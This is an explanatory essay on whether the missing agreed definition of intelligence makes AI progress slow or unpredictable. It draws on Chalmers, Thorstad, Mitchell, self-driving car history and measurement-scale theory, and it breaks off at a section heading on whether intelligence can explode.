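# Does the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence show that AI progress is slow or unpredictable?

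## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that take intelligence in people, such as playing chess, proving theorems and holding a conversation. At the Dartmouth College workshop of 1956, where the field began, some of the scientists preferred the name "complex information processing", as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Psychologists already found the word "intelligence" awkward. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring, explaining the new mental tests to magazine readers, settled for "Intelligence is what the tests test." Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes the line as a concession, since testers could score the tests but nobody could say what they were scoring.

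Researchers still don't agree on a definition of intelligence. This now matters outside psychology, because companies, governments and forecasters make claims about how fast AI is improving and when it will reach a given level. A common objection is that these claims are meaningless, because without knowing what intelligence is, nobody can say how quickly machines are gaining it or when they will have enough.

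### The inference

Spelled out, the reply has these steps:

1. Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence.
2. Without an agreed definition of a thing, there is no agreed measure of it.
3. So there is no agreed measure of intelligence.
4. So (a) progress in AI is slow, or (b) nobody can forecast it.

People who make this argument usually state only the first premise and one of the conclusions, and leave the reader to fill in the steps between. Some conclude only that claims of fast progress lack support. This weaker conclusion is about what people know, and it could be true whether progress is fast, slow or somewhere in between.

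### Benchmarks, AGI and operational definitions

AI researchers do their daily work without settling what intelligence is. They compare systems by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, much like school exams. FrontierMath, for example, is a collection of problems that take professional mathematicians hours to solve. Testers distinguish the score from the construct, the property that the test is meant to measure. A student can cram for an exam and learn little, and an AI system might similarly score well on any benchmark without having much of the property the benchmark is meant to measure.

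Benchmarks also stop distinguishing the best systems once those systems answer nearly every question correctly. Researchers then call the benchmark saturated. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. The next model can score at most 2.4 percentage points higher, however much better it is.

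Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a contested term for AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Mitchell dates its popularity to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some computer scientists felt that their colleagues had narrowed the field to single feats such as chess. At first, an AGI also had to do physical work, such as fixing a car, but robotics lagged and many people dropped that requirement. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy researcher Helen Toner points out that definitions differ on, among other things, whether AGI must match people or outperform them, whether it must do so on all tasks or only cognitive ones, and whether what matters is doing paid work or learning as efficiently as a person does. These differences matter because actual systems are far better than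 people at some things and far worse at others, so whether a system counts as AGI depends on the details of the definition. Toner notes that it used to seem possible that the differences would hardly matter, because one could imagine AI progressing smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human.

An operational definition avoids the dispute by naming an observable test or procedure that decides whether a word applies. The classic example is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with this game because the concept resisted definition. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson also replaced the question when asked when machines would reach human level. He estimated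 instead when AI would do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, giving a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Someone else could choose a different test, and the same system may pass one and fail the other.

### Three things that may be missing

Someone who says "nobody can define intelligence" may mean that there is no formal definition, no agreed definition, or no practical measure of it.

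Formal definitions of intelligence exist. They are exact enough to settle every case they cover, and are usually written in mathematics. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published one, a formula that scores a machine by its expected performance across every computable environment.

There is no agreed definition of intelligence, and people differ on how deep the disagreement goes. Legg and Hutter collected about 70 informal definitions from experts. Notes from the Circus stresses that no two of them fully agree. *What is Intelligence?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, instead says that the definitions converge on an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Both readings can be right, since the definitions can share a core and still vary widely around it. But at least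 one dispute is about the core. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, contrasts the common habit of judging AI by what it can do with the view of the researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns to do things. A machine that passes every exam after reading most of the internet would rate very highly on what it can do, but perhaps poorly by Chollet's definition.

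It is hard to say whether researchers have a practical measure of intelligence. They have hundreds of usable tests of particular skills, and anyone who adopts an operational definition gets a usable test with it. But the field has no accepted test of general intelligence, according to AGI Society. An exact definition doesn't necessarily provide a usable test, since nobody can compute the value of Legg and Hutter's formula. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) says that no existing definition has wide agreement and that most are impractical to implement and test.

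So the opening premise is true if it means that no definition is generally agreed on, but false if it means that no formal definition exists. Hardly anyone disputes the lack of agreement, and people who build tests accept it as readily as sceptics do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) and *A Definition of AGI* both start from the lack of a clear definition or measure, and each then proposes a way of measuring.

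### Slow and unpredictable

"Slow" describes how quickly something changes, and "unpredictable" describes how well people can say beforehand what it will do. Something can be one without being the other. The Atlantic Ocean widens by a few centimetres a year, and geologists can say with some confidence how much wider it will be in a century. A wildfire in a shifting wind can cross a valley in an hour, and nobody knows that morning which valley it will cross. Fast events can also be predictable. An eclipse's shadow crosses a continent quickly, but astronomers work out its path and timing decades earlier.

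Treating "slow" and "unpredictable" as the same claim makes a position very hard to argue with. Someone who holds it can respond to rapidly rising scores by saying that nobody predicted them, and to a successful forecast by saying that the progress was small. Predictability also depends on what someone is trying to predict. A forecaster might predict next year's score on a benchmark to within a few points and have no idea when a machine could run a company.

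### Who has voiced the worry

Some of the plainest statements come from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel ran from 2011 to 2013. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) indexes them. Kruel e-mailed AI researchers and asked, among other things, by what year they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence. Pat Hayes, a past president of AAAI, the American association of AI researchers, declined to answer: "I do not accept this (common) notion of 'human-level intelligence' as meaningful." William Uther wrote of human-level AGI, "I do not think this term is well defined." Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh wrote, "I don't think the concept of 'human-level machine intelligence' is well formed." MIRI's essay quotes all three.

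Besides the vague wording, they objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Uther complained that the question does this even though machines already beat the best humans at chess and no robot could clean up a child's messy bedroom. Hayes denied that intelligence is like sea level, which can be measured on a single scale. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy (2017) rejected the idea of an IQ-style ladder on which each species has its own rung and AI climbs past them one by one. Bundy instead described a space with many dimensions, in which AI moves in many directions.

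None of the three inferred from this how fast AI is progressing. Hayes called progress in AI slow but steady, but as a separate remark. Bundy was "not holding my breath" for AGI, citing unsolved problems in commonsense reasoning and experience of many cycles of hype. Uther didn't refuse to look ahead, but thought a question about automating science would be much clearer than one about human-level AGI. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, came closest to making the whole inference in one reply. He called intelligence "extremely hard to define, even harder to measure", wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog, and warned that any prediction of his would probably be quite inaccurate. But he blamed the inaccuracy on how far ahead the questions reached.

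More recent critics object to talk of AGI. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that claims of imminent AGI could muddle people's understanding of the technology they have. Of ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that Chollet designed to test flexible reasoning, Recht said: "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird." He also called current models "definitely useful" and said of their general intelligence, "I don't think it matters". Someone could agree that it doesn't matter and still believe that AI is improving very quickly. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer quoted in the same article, comes closer to the claim that AI progress is unpredictable. He said that because the goal is so poorly defined, there is no roadmap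 for reaching it and no reliable way to identify it.

Others want to drop the term. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, call AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent form. Those colleagues include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI runs, so the criticism also comes from within the field.

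The most direct form of the worry about forecasting is that AGI is not a coherent threshold, so there is nothing to predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this objection to some AI researchers. For example, a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. The same work still holds that forecasts of capabilities and automation are useful for decisions. Notes from the Circus raises a similar doubt that doesn't depend on the missing definition. The essay argues that nobody has shown that intelligence, whatever it turns out to be, comes in amounts, and that a forecaster who extends a straight line of "intelligence" into the future has assumed that it does.

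Some people on discussion forums put the case about speed more bluntly. They grant that scores are rising and models are getting cheaper to run, but say that intelligence itself has barely advanced. They compare benchmarks to the playing strength of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which rose steeply in the mid-2010s without anyone taking the rise for growth in general intelligence. Other forum users object to arguments that depend on the word "intelligence". One reader of *Don't expect AGI anytime soon* asked its author to set the word aside and name a specific capability that machines would need in order to take over, and that they might well have in 500 years but had no chance of having by 2043. The author replied that semantics is a matter of substance. A speaker in *AGI considered harmful* finds it weird that everyone now says AGI is badly specified and then discusses when it will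 arrive.

### What would count as evidence

To judge whether progress is slow, we can compare scores on tests that start from different ideas of intelligence. If scores rose steeply over the same years on tests built on rival definitions and on tests built on none, the lack of agreement would make little difference to the verdict, and the conclusion that progress is slow would be doubtful. If scores rose only on tests that nobody had tied to a definition, and stayed flat on tests built on a carefully considered one, the forum writers would have a good case. If progress were fast by one definition and slow by another, we could conclude only that "fast" means little until the speaker says what is improving.

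Testing whether AI progress is predictable requires forecasts with a resolution criterion, a rule fixed beforehand for deciding whether the event happened. If careful forecasts of this kind did no better than guesses, or if small changes in the wording of the target moved experts' dates by decades, that would support the inference from the lack of an agreed definition to unpredictability. The inference would be weaker if forecasters regularly got such events right, within their stated margins, while intelligence still had no agreed definition.

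Evidence that AI progress is slow or unpredictable does not by itself support inferring either from the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence. AI might advance slowly because of a chip shortage, or surprise forecasters because someone found a new training method. The conclusion would then be true, but the inference would be no stronger. Its defenders need cases in which the lack of an agreed definition held back research or made a forecast wrong.

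## Conceptual arguments: does the conclusion follow?

Even if every premise were true, it would not follow that progress is slow. The premises are about what people can say about intelligence, whereas the conclusion is about what is happening to the machines. Suppose a flood carries away the gauge that a town uses to measure its river. Nobody can now say how many centimetres an hour the water is rising, but that is no reason to conclude that it is rising slowly or quickly.

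The lack of a measure of intelligence is a problem for claims of slow progress as well as claims of fast progress, because both require comparing how much intelligence AI had before with how much it has now. The weaker conclusion that claims of fast progress lack support follows only if a general measure of intelligence is the only support they could have. They could also be supported by evidence that AI systems can now do specific tasks they couldn't do before. Assuming that progress is slow until someone proves otherwise may be sensible, but that assumption rests on a general expectation about technology, and it would be just as sensible if everyone agreed on a definition of intelligence.

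The lack of an agreed definition is more closely related to the claim that nobody can forecast AI than to the claim that progress is slow, because it also concerns what people can say. If nobody can decide whether a machine has human-level intelligence, nobody can check a forecast of the year one will have it. But this affects only forecasts that depend on the word "intelligence". People can check a forecast that a program will beat the world chess champion within ten years without defining intelligence.

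### Definitions that came late

In MIRI's essay on what intelligence is, Luke Muehlhauser (2013) rejects the assumption that a field has to define its subject before it can make progress. He quotes the physicist Milan Ćirković, who says precise definitions usually come at the end of research in a field. People had been calculating for thousands of years before mathematicians defined "number" in the modern sense, which they did only after developing axiomatic set theory in the twentieth century. Mathematicians also used the square root of −1 for about two hundred years before they could say what it was, because it shortened their work and gave correct results.

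Muehlhauser took these examples from mathematics, a field that succeeded, so they show only that a field can do without an agreed definition, not that fields usually can. Mathematicians could also agree on particular answers before they agreed on definitions. Two merchants with no theory of number who add up the same column of figures will get the same total, or find out which of them made a mistake. A late definition probably does little harm where people can agree in this way.

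### Self-driving cars

Muehlhauser's main example is the self-driving car, a term that people have used loosely since the 1930s. He asks whether each of a series of vehicles qualifies, including a car that follows a buried cable. A modified 1955 Studebaker detected obstacles with sound waves and braked by itself, but it could steer only through preprogrammed turns. In the 1980s a vehicle called VaMoRs steered by computer vision but wasn't ready for public roads, and in 1995 Navlab crossed the United States, driving itself for 98.2% of the trip. By 2013 Google's car had covered more than 500,000 miles without an accident under computer control, though it still had trouble with snow-covered roads and difficult merges. It is hard to say which of these was the first self-driving car, but Muehlhauser concludes that the lack of a precise definition doesn't seem to have hindered progress very much.

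Engineers could still tell which of two cars was better. As Muehlhauser notes, they measured accident rates, speed, how often a car got stuck and how much of the time it could drive unassisted. The vehicle industry got a detailed set of terms only in January 2014, when SAE International, which writes vehicle standards, published *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving*. The taxonomy distinguished conditional, high and full automation from features that only help a human driver, such as emergency braking. In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), Eley, King and colleagues describe how SAE kept revising these definitions, both to reflect what engineers had learned and to help them learn more.

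Useful self-driving cars took more than eighty years, and a sceptic could argue that the vagueness of the term may have held them back. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists confident forecasts that they would arrive by 2020, including Elon Musk's promise in 2019 of over a million cars with full self-driving a year later. None of these came true, even though engineers had had a precise vocabulary for six years by 2020, when SAE's definitions were already in print. The obstacles that Muehlhauser and Mitchell describe are also unrelated to definitions. Snow covers the lane markings, and understanding a street scene is much harder than it feels to people, who do it without thinking.

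Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, then went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, as El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports. But in November Waymo took its cars off all US freeways after a number of traffic incidents, according to FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*. The number of rides also depends on money and permits, so it probably overstates how quickly the driving itself improved. Still, "self-driving car" was a vague term both when progress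 was slow and when rides rose tenfold in about two years, so its vagueness can hardly have set the pace.

Changing definitions did cause trouble for forecasters. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) explains that "self driving car" originally meant any car that could operate without a driver, either on board or remote, and that people mostly imagined a family car. The term now means a taxi service whose cars still get help from people working remotely. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic signals. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked the intersections.

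Brooks predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let riders freely choose their pickup and drop-off points, even within a restricted area. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* still listed that prediction as open in mid-2026, though many Waymo passengers would probably say it had already failed. Brooks also predicted that such services wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He relaxed his standard for that prediction to allow remote helpers, and he still expects to be right.

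So Muehlhauser seems to be right about progress, but the car example partly supports the sceptic on forecasting. The problem only affects forecasts that use the vague word. Anyone who predicted how many paid rides Waymo would give each week could check the prediction by counting the rides.

The comparison with self-driving cars makes AI progress look easier to judge than it is. Everyone who works on self-driving cars wants them to arrive without hitting anything, so they mostly agree on which results are better. Muehlhauser says that AI researchers also have many precise measures, but he admits it is hard to know how much each improvement contributes towards AGI. Some philosophers, like Hayes, Uther and Bundy, doubt that the improvements add up to any one thing.

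### Is there one thing to measure?

The philosopher David Chalmers met this doubt when he argued that machines could become vastly more intelligent than people. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, then AI more intelligent than any human (AI+), and then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse (AI++). When Chalmers presented the argument in a talk in New York, several audience members objected that intelligence is notoriously hard to define and harder to measure, and that he would need a measure to tell AI from AI+. One philosopher in the audience also complained that AI had made little progress after decades of attempts. But if nobody can tell AI from AI+ without a measure, it is unclear how anyone could tell that there had been little progress.

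Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Both ranges are enormous, and there is no natural way to list their members or decide how much each should count. Someone could still choose a list and weights and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but someone else could get a very different number from an equally sensible list.

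For example, a machine might improve from 40 to 90 points out of 100 at translation but stay at 5 points at folding laundry. Its average rises by 25 points if the two tasks count equally and by 5 if laundry counts for nine tenths of the total, and no fact about the machine determines which average to use.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it is superhuman at some things but makes mistakes that few people would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. In people, a high IQ score may go along with a wider set of abilities. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but it would be silly to conclude that they can do everything a person with the same score can. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that boosters can't use an IQ score as evidence that a system has a broadly humanlike set of abilities, and that sceptics can't use one bizarre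 failure as evidence that it lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it.

The objection that intelligence has no single scale is much better than the complaint that nobody has defined intelligence, because agreeing on a definition wouldn't remove it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer a definition, and it leads them to deny that there is a single scale. They conclude that if nobody can put intelligences in order along a line, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". By the same reasoning, it can't be intelligence that grows slowly, so both sides would have to say which abilities they mean. We could still make some overall comparisons. If a new system is at least as good as an old one at every task and better at many, it will come out ahead however we weight the tasks, though how far ahead will depend on the weights.

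### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers saw this difficulty, and in the same paper he rebuilt his argument using two specific abilities instead of intelligence. The first, G, helps its owner build machines with more of G. Programming is a plausible candidate. The second, H, is an ability we care about, such as skill at a certain kind of reasoning.

Chalmers supposes that each system has a positive number for each ability, and that a larger number always means more of it. He then defines two ways in which G can track H within some class of systems:

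- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever one system has more G than another, its advantage in H is at least as large, as a ratio. In symbols, whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A system with twice as much G has at least twice as much H.
- G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H we name, there is some level of G above which every system has more H than that. It might take a thousandfold increase in G to bring a hundredfold increase in H.

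He also defines G′, the ability to build systems that have G. A system's G′ is the highest level of G that it could give to something it builds. G is *self-amplifying*, starting from us, if we can build something with more G than we have, and if G strictly tracks G′ throughout the line of systems descended from us, in which each has more G than its builder.

Suppose people build a machine with 10% more G than they have. Because G strictly tracks G′, the machine's ability to build machines is at least 10% greater than ours. It can therefore build a machine with at least 10% more G than itself, and that machine can do the same. The 49th machine has more than a hundred times the human level of G. If G also loosely tracks H, then H will pass any given level once G is high enough. Chalmers adds that this holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps systems from using abilities they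 have, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine.

So a person can argue for explosive progress without an agreed definition of intelligence, and even without believing that intelligence exists. But the argument needs premises about actual machines, which Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved. G has to keep amplifying itself for as many generations as the argument requires. It also has to correlate with abilities that matter to us, and Chalmers calls the extent to which abilities correlate a "substantive open question". He thinks it more plausible that G correlates with the ability to do science than with the ability to be happy.

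He makes this requirement easier to meet. The tracking has to hold only among machines of some type we could build, not among all possible machines. G also need only track the ability to build machines with H, since an engineer can design a happy machine without being happy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still give a reason to worry, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. But people can investigate that by giving many systems many different tests.

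The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers, in a reply also titled *The Singularity*, answered that such a measure will at least capture something humans care about. The choice of scale matters more, since Chalmers grants that the argument for an explosion would almost certainly fail on a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The argument is also about growth over generations of machines, not years, so to conclude that the explosion will be quick, Chalmers has to add that later machines will run on much faster hardware than brains.

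### Chasing the wrong thing

A stronger version of the sceptic's argument is that researchers who can't say what they are looking for may spend decades looking in the wrong place. The missing definition would then be a cause of slow progress, which would supply the link between words and machines that the first version lacked.

Mitchell comes close to this view. She thinks AI has swung repeatedly between high hopes and disappointment partly because researchers understand so little about intelligence. They tend to treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, as people did with the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon,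 an analogy that Dreyfus and later Mitchell repeated.

The names researchers give their tests make this mistake easier to make. When a program outscores people on a test called "reading comprehension", journalists report that computers read better than people, although the program may only have found statistical shortcuts to the answers. Mitchell concludes that researchers need a better vocabulary for what machines can do, both to make progress and to assess it.

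All this is plausible, but a missing definition isn't enough to show that it happened. That requires evidence that researchers were taking the wrong approach, and Mitchell offers some. She reports that the systems of 2021 made strange errors in situations unlike their training data, often couldn't apply what they had learned to new tasks, and lacked common sense. She could identify these failings without defining intelligence, and others can check whether later systems share them.

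Two of her examples look different five years later. Driverless cars now give half a million paid rides a week. Whether or not GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, OpenAI's later models are far more capable, and GPT-6 Astra has a near-perfect score on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Someone who sides with Dreyfus could reply that success in research mathematics still isn't progress towards general intelligence, and that may be right. But they could say the same about any future achievement unless they specify beforehand what would count as general intelligence, and for that they need a definition of their own, or at least a test.

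Agreement on a definition also probably would not have kept researchers from pursuing the wrong goal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recall that people once regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of human intellect and changed their minds after machines achieved it. If the founders of AI had agreed to define intelligence as the ability to play chess, the whole field would have pursued the wrong goal despite having a clear definition. Pursuing the wrong goal can still be useful, however. Mitchell quotes the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who likened AI to alchemy in 1977 but added that the alchemists' practical experience gave chemistry the data it needed to become a science.

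The first-step fallacy is more useful as a warning about forecasts. People commit it when they see a machine do one impressive thing and assume that it will soon do the rest. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. We can tell that he was wrong without agreeing on what intelligence is. His forecast failed because the work was much harder than he thought.

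### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Anyone who argues that AI progress is slow needs to explain what slows it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he doubts that the intelligence of self-improving machines would then grow explosively. He holds that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead.

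One argument is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the US. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Thorstad sees no reason why AI research should be an exception, even if machines do it, because the remaining ideas would be hard for them to find too.

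Bottlenecks are another reason. If engineers can speed up only nine tenths of the work in a program, the program will never run more than ten times faster, however fast that part becomes. Some bottlenecks are physical. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms wide.

Thorstad also argues that ability grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad argues that anyone who does want to say so should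 explain in what sense it is true. This is the only place where he asks his opponents what they mean by "intelligent".

These reasons bear directly on Chalmers's argument, which needs each gain in ability to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build the next machine. Chalmers considers the possibility that gains shrink, with a 10% gain leading to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never reach 22%, however many machines followed. He thinks proportionate gains are more likely, and argues that a modest difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy ideas were still available. He also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person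 was modest.

Thorstad's argument does not depend on an agreed definition of intelligence. If researchers settled on one tomorrow, the easy ideas would still run out. Evidence could also prove Thorstad wrong, for instance by showing that AI research was getting more productive over many years.

But Thorstad's conclusion is narrower than "progress is slow". On one model that he attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles within 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years instead, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. That is too slow for most believers in an intelligence explosion, but almost anyone else would call it fast.

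Thorstad's own evidence also includes a field that kept up its pace as ideas got harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen, yet chip capacity kept doubling about every two years because companies put far more people and money into the work. Thorstad considers this unsustainable for chips. Whether it is sustainable for AI depends partly on how much of the research AI systems can take over, and whether that extra labour makes up for the falling returns.

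## Measurement theory: what kind of scale "slow" and "fast" require

Counting transistors shows whether chip capacity doubled in two years. It is much less clear how anyone would check whether intelligence had doubled, in two years or in 7.5 months. Claiming that something doubled requires a stronger measurement scale than claiming that it improved, and claiming that it sped up requires a scale somewhere between the two.

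Psychologists argued about this for sensation long before anyone did for AI. In 1932 the British Association appointed a committee of 19 to decide whether people can measure sensations, such as how loud a sound seems. After seven years of debate, the members still disagreed. One held that any law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its cause was meaningless until someone explained what it would mean to add two sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that the members were disagreeing about the word "measurement". Stevens, who had helped build the loudness scale that the committee used as its test case, defined measurement very broadly as assigning numbers to things by a consistent rule. He thought the useful question was what the rule lets people conclude from the numbers.

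### Order, differences and ratios

Stevens sorted scales by how far someone can change the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale gives only the order. For example, geologists rank minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, based on which minerals can scratch which. Scratching doesn't show how much harder one mineral is than another, so the numbers 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100 would work just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of people rating their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7. There is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 is as big as the step from 6 to 7.

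An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. In Celsius, for example, the gap between 10°C and 20°C equals the gap between 20°C and 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same two temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so only the unit is arbitrary. Lengths, counts and periods of time are on ratio scales. Dates are on an interval scale because a calendar's starting year is a convention.

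*On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) sets out the general rule that a conclusion from measurements is valid only if it stays true under every change of numbers the scale permits. By this rule, "this model is better than last year's" requires only a scale that puts models in order. "Progress is accelerating" means that this year's gain is larger than last year's, so it requires a scale on which we can compare differences. "Twice as intelligent" requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful.

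Calling progress "slow" or "fast" also requires comparable differences. A speed is a gain divided by a time, and people judge it slow or fast by comparing it with another speed, such as last year's or the one they expected. With only an ordinal scale, we can say that AI improved, but not that it improved slowly or quickly.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, like the scale of mineral hardness, though he thought they were meant to approximate interval scales. He saw no need to define zero intelligence. Psychologists can rank schoolchildren without a zero, but calling one machine twice as intelligent as another requires one. Chalmers's definition of AI+, AI more intelligent than any human, requires only an ordering. His definition of AI++ requires at least an interval scale, because we have to compare its lead over the most intelligent human with that human's lead over a mouse.

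### One benchmark, three verdicts

Suppose a company releases one model a year, and three successive models score 2%, 12% and 50% on the same benchmark. The gains are 10 and then 38 percentage points, so progress is accelerating sharply.

A statistician might object that percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, and use log-odds instead. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of successes per failure, ln(p/(1−p)). On this scale the three scores become −3.89, −1.99 and 0, so progress is nearly steady. Someone else might count doublings of the score and conclude that progress is slowing.

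| Scale | First gain | Second gain | Progress is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 38 | accelerating |
| Log-odds | 1.90 | 1.99 | nearly steady |
| Doublings of the score | 2.58 | 2.06 | slowing |

The arithmetic is correct, and everyone agrees about which tasks each model solved. As a count of tasks, the score is on a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that the third model solved 25 times as many as the first. Using the score to measure ability is a problem because the score also depends on how many easy and hard tasks the benchmark's designers chose to include. If they had included more very easy tasks, the first model might have scored 20%, and the first gain would look quite different even though the models were the same.

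Log-odds don't solve this problem. On that scale, going from 2% to 3% counts for about ten times as much as going from 49% to 50%. That weighting may be right for some benchmarks, but somebody has to argue for it.

Larroulet Philippi points out that researchers often know more than the order but less than they would need for an interval scale. They may know that the steps on a scale are unequal but that no step is three or more times as large as any other. If we knew this about the percentage points on our benchmark, the 38 later points would outweigh the 10 earlier ones, because the 10 earlier points would be worth less than 30 later ones. We could then conclude that progress had accelerated, and reject both log-odds and doublings as measures of ability. So even without a proper unit of ability, people can sometimes work out whether progress is speeding up, if they know enough about how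 the difficulty of the tasks varies.

The choice of scale already causes confusion in chess. Researchers rate chess programs in Elo points. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Every extra 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and therefore exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord doesn't think it is clear which description is better. This weakens one item in Thorstad's case against explosive growth, the finding that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess. It doesn't affect his evidence from drug research, where he counted approved drugs.

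### Dates survive a change of scale

The three people who disagree about our benchmark agree that the third model was the first to reach 50%. That threshold is 0 on the log-odds scale and 4.64 doublings above the first model's score, but the same model reaches it on the same day under any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores.

To forecast when a model will pass a threshold, a forecaster needs an ordered scale, a threshold on it and a way to extrapolate. The extrapolation depends on the choice of scale. Suppose that after the second model, three forecasters each assume that next year's gain will equal last year's. The one who measures gains in percentage points expects a score of 22% next year, and 50% in almost four years. The one who uses log-odds expects 48% next year and 50% soon after. The one who counts doublings expects 72% next year, after passing 50% in under ten months.

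Stevens would have objected to all of them. He held that, strictly speaking, nobody may draw straight lines between points on an ordinal scale, because whether the scale is linear is what is in question. But he also admitted that psychologists often got fruitful results from statistics their scales didn't permit, and he saw no point in outlawing them.

Forecasters can also test which line predicts best. When the third model scores 50%, the log-odds prediction is the closest. The scores are invented, so this isn't evidence for log-odds, and one success with real scores wouldn't prove much. But if straight lines in log-odds kept predicting the right dates on many benchmarks, forecasters would have a good reason to use them, even if nobody ever showed that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability.

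This only helps with thresholds that somebody has fixed. "Human-level" isn't one, because people would put it at different points on the scale.

### Can intelligence explode?

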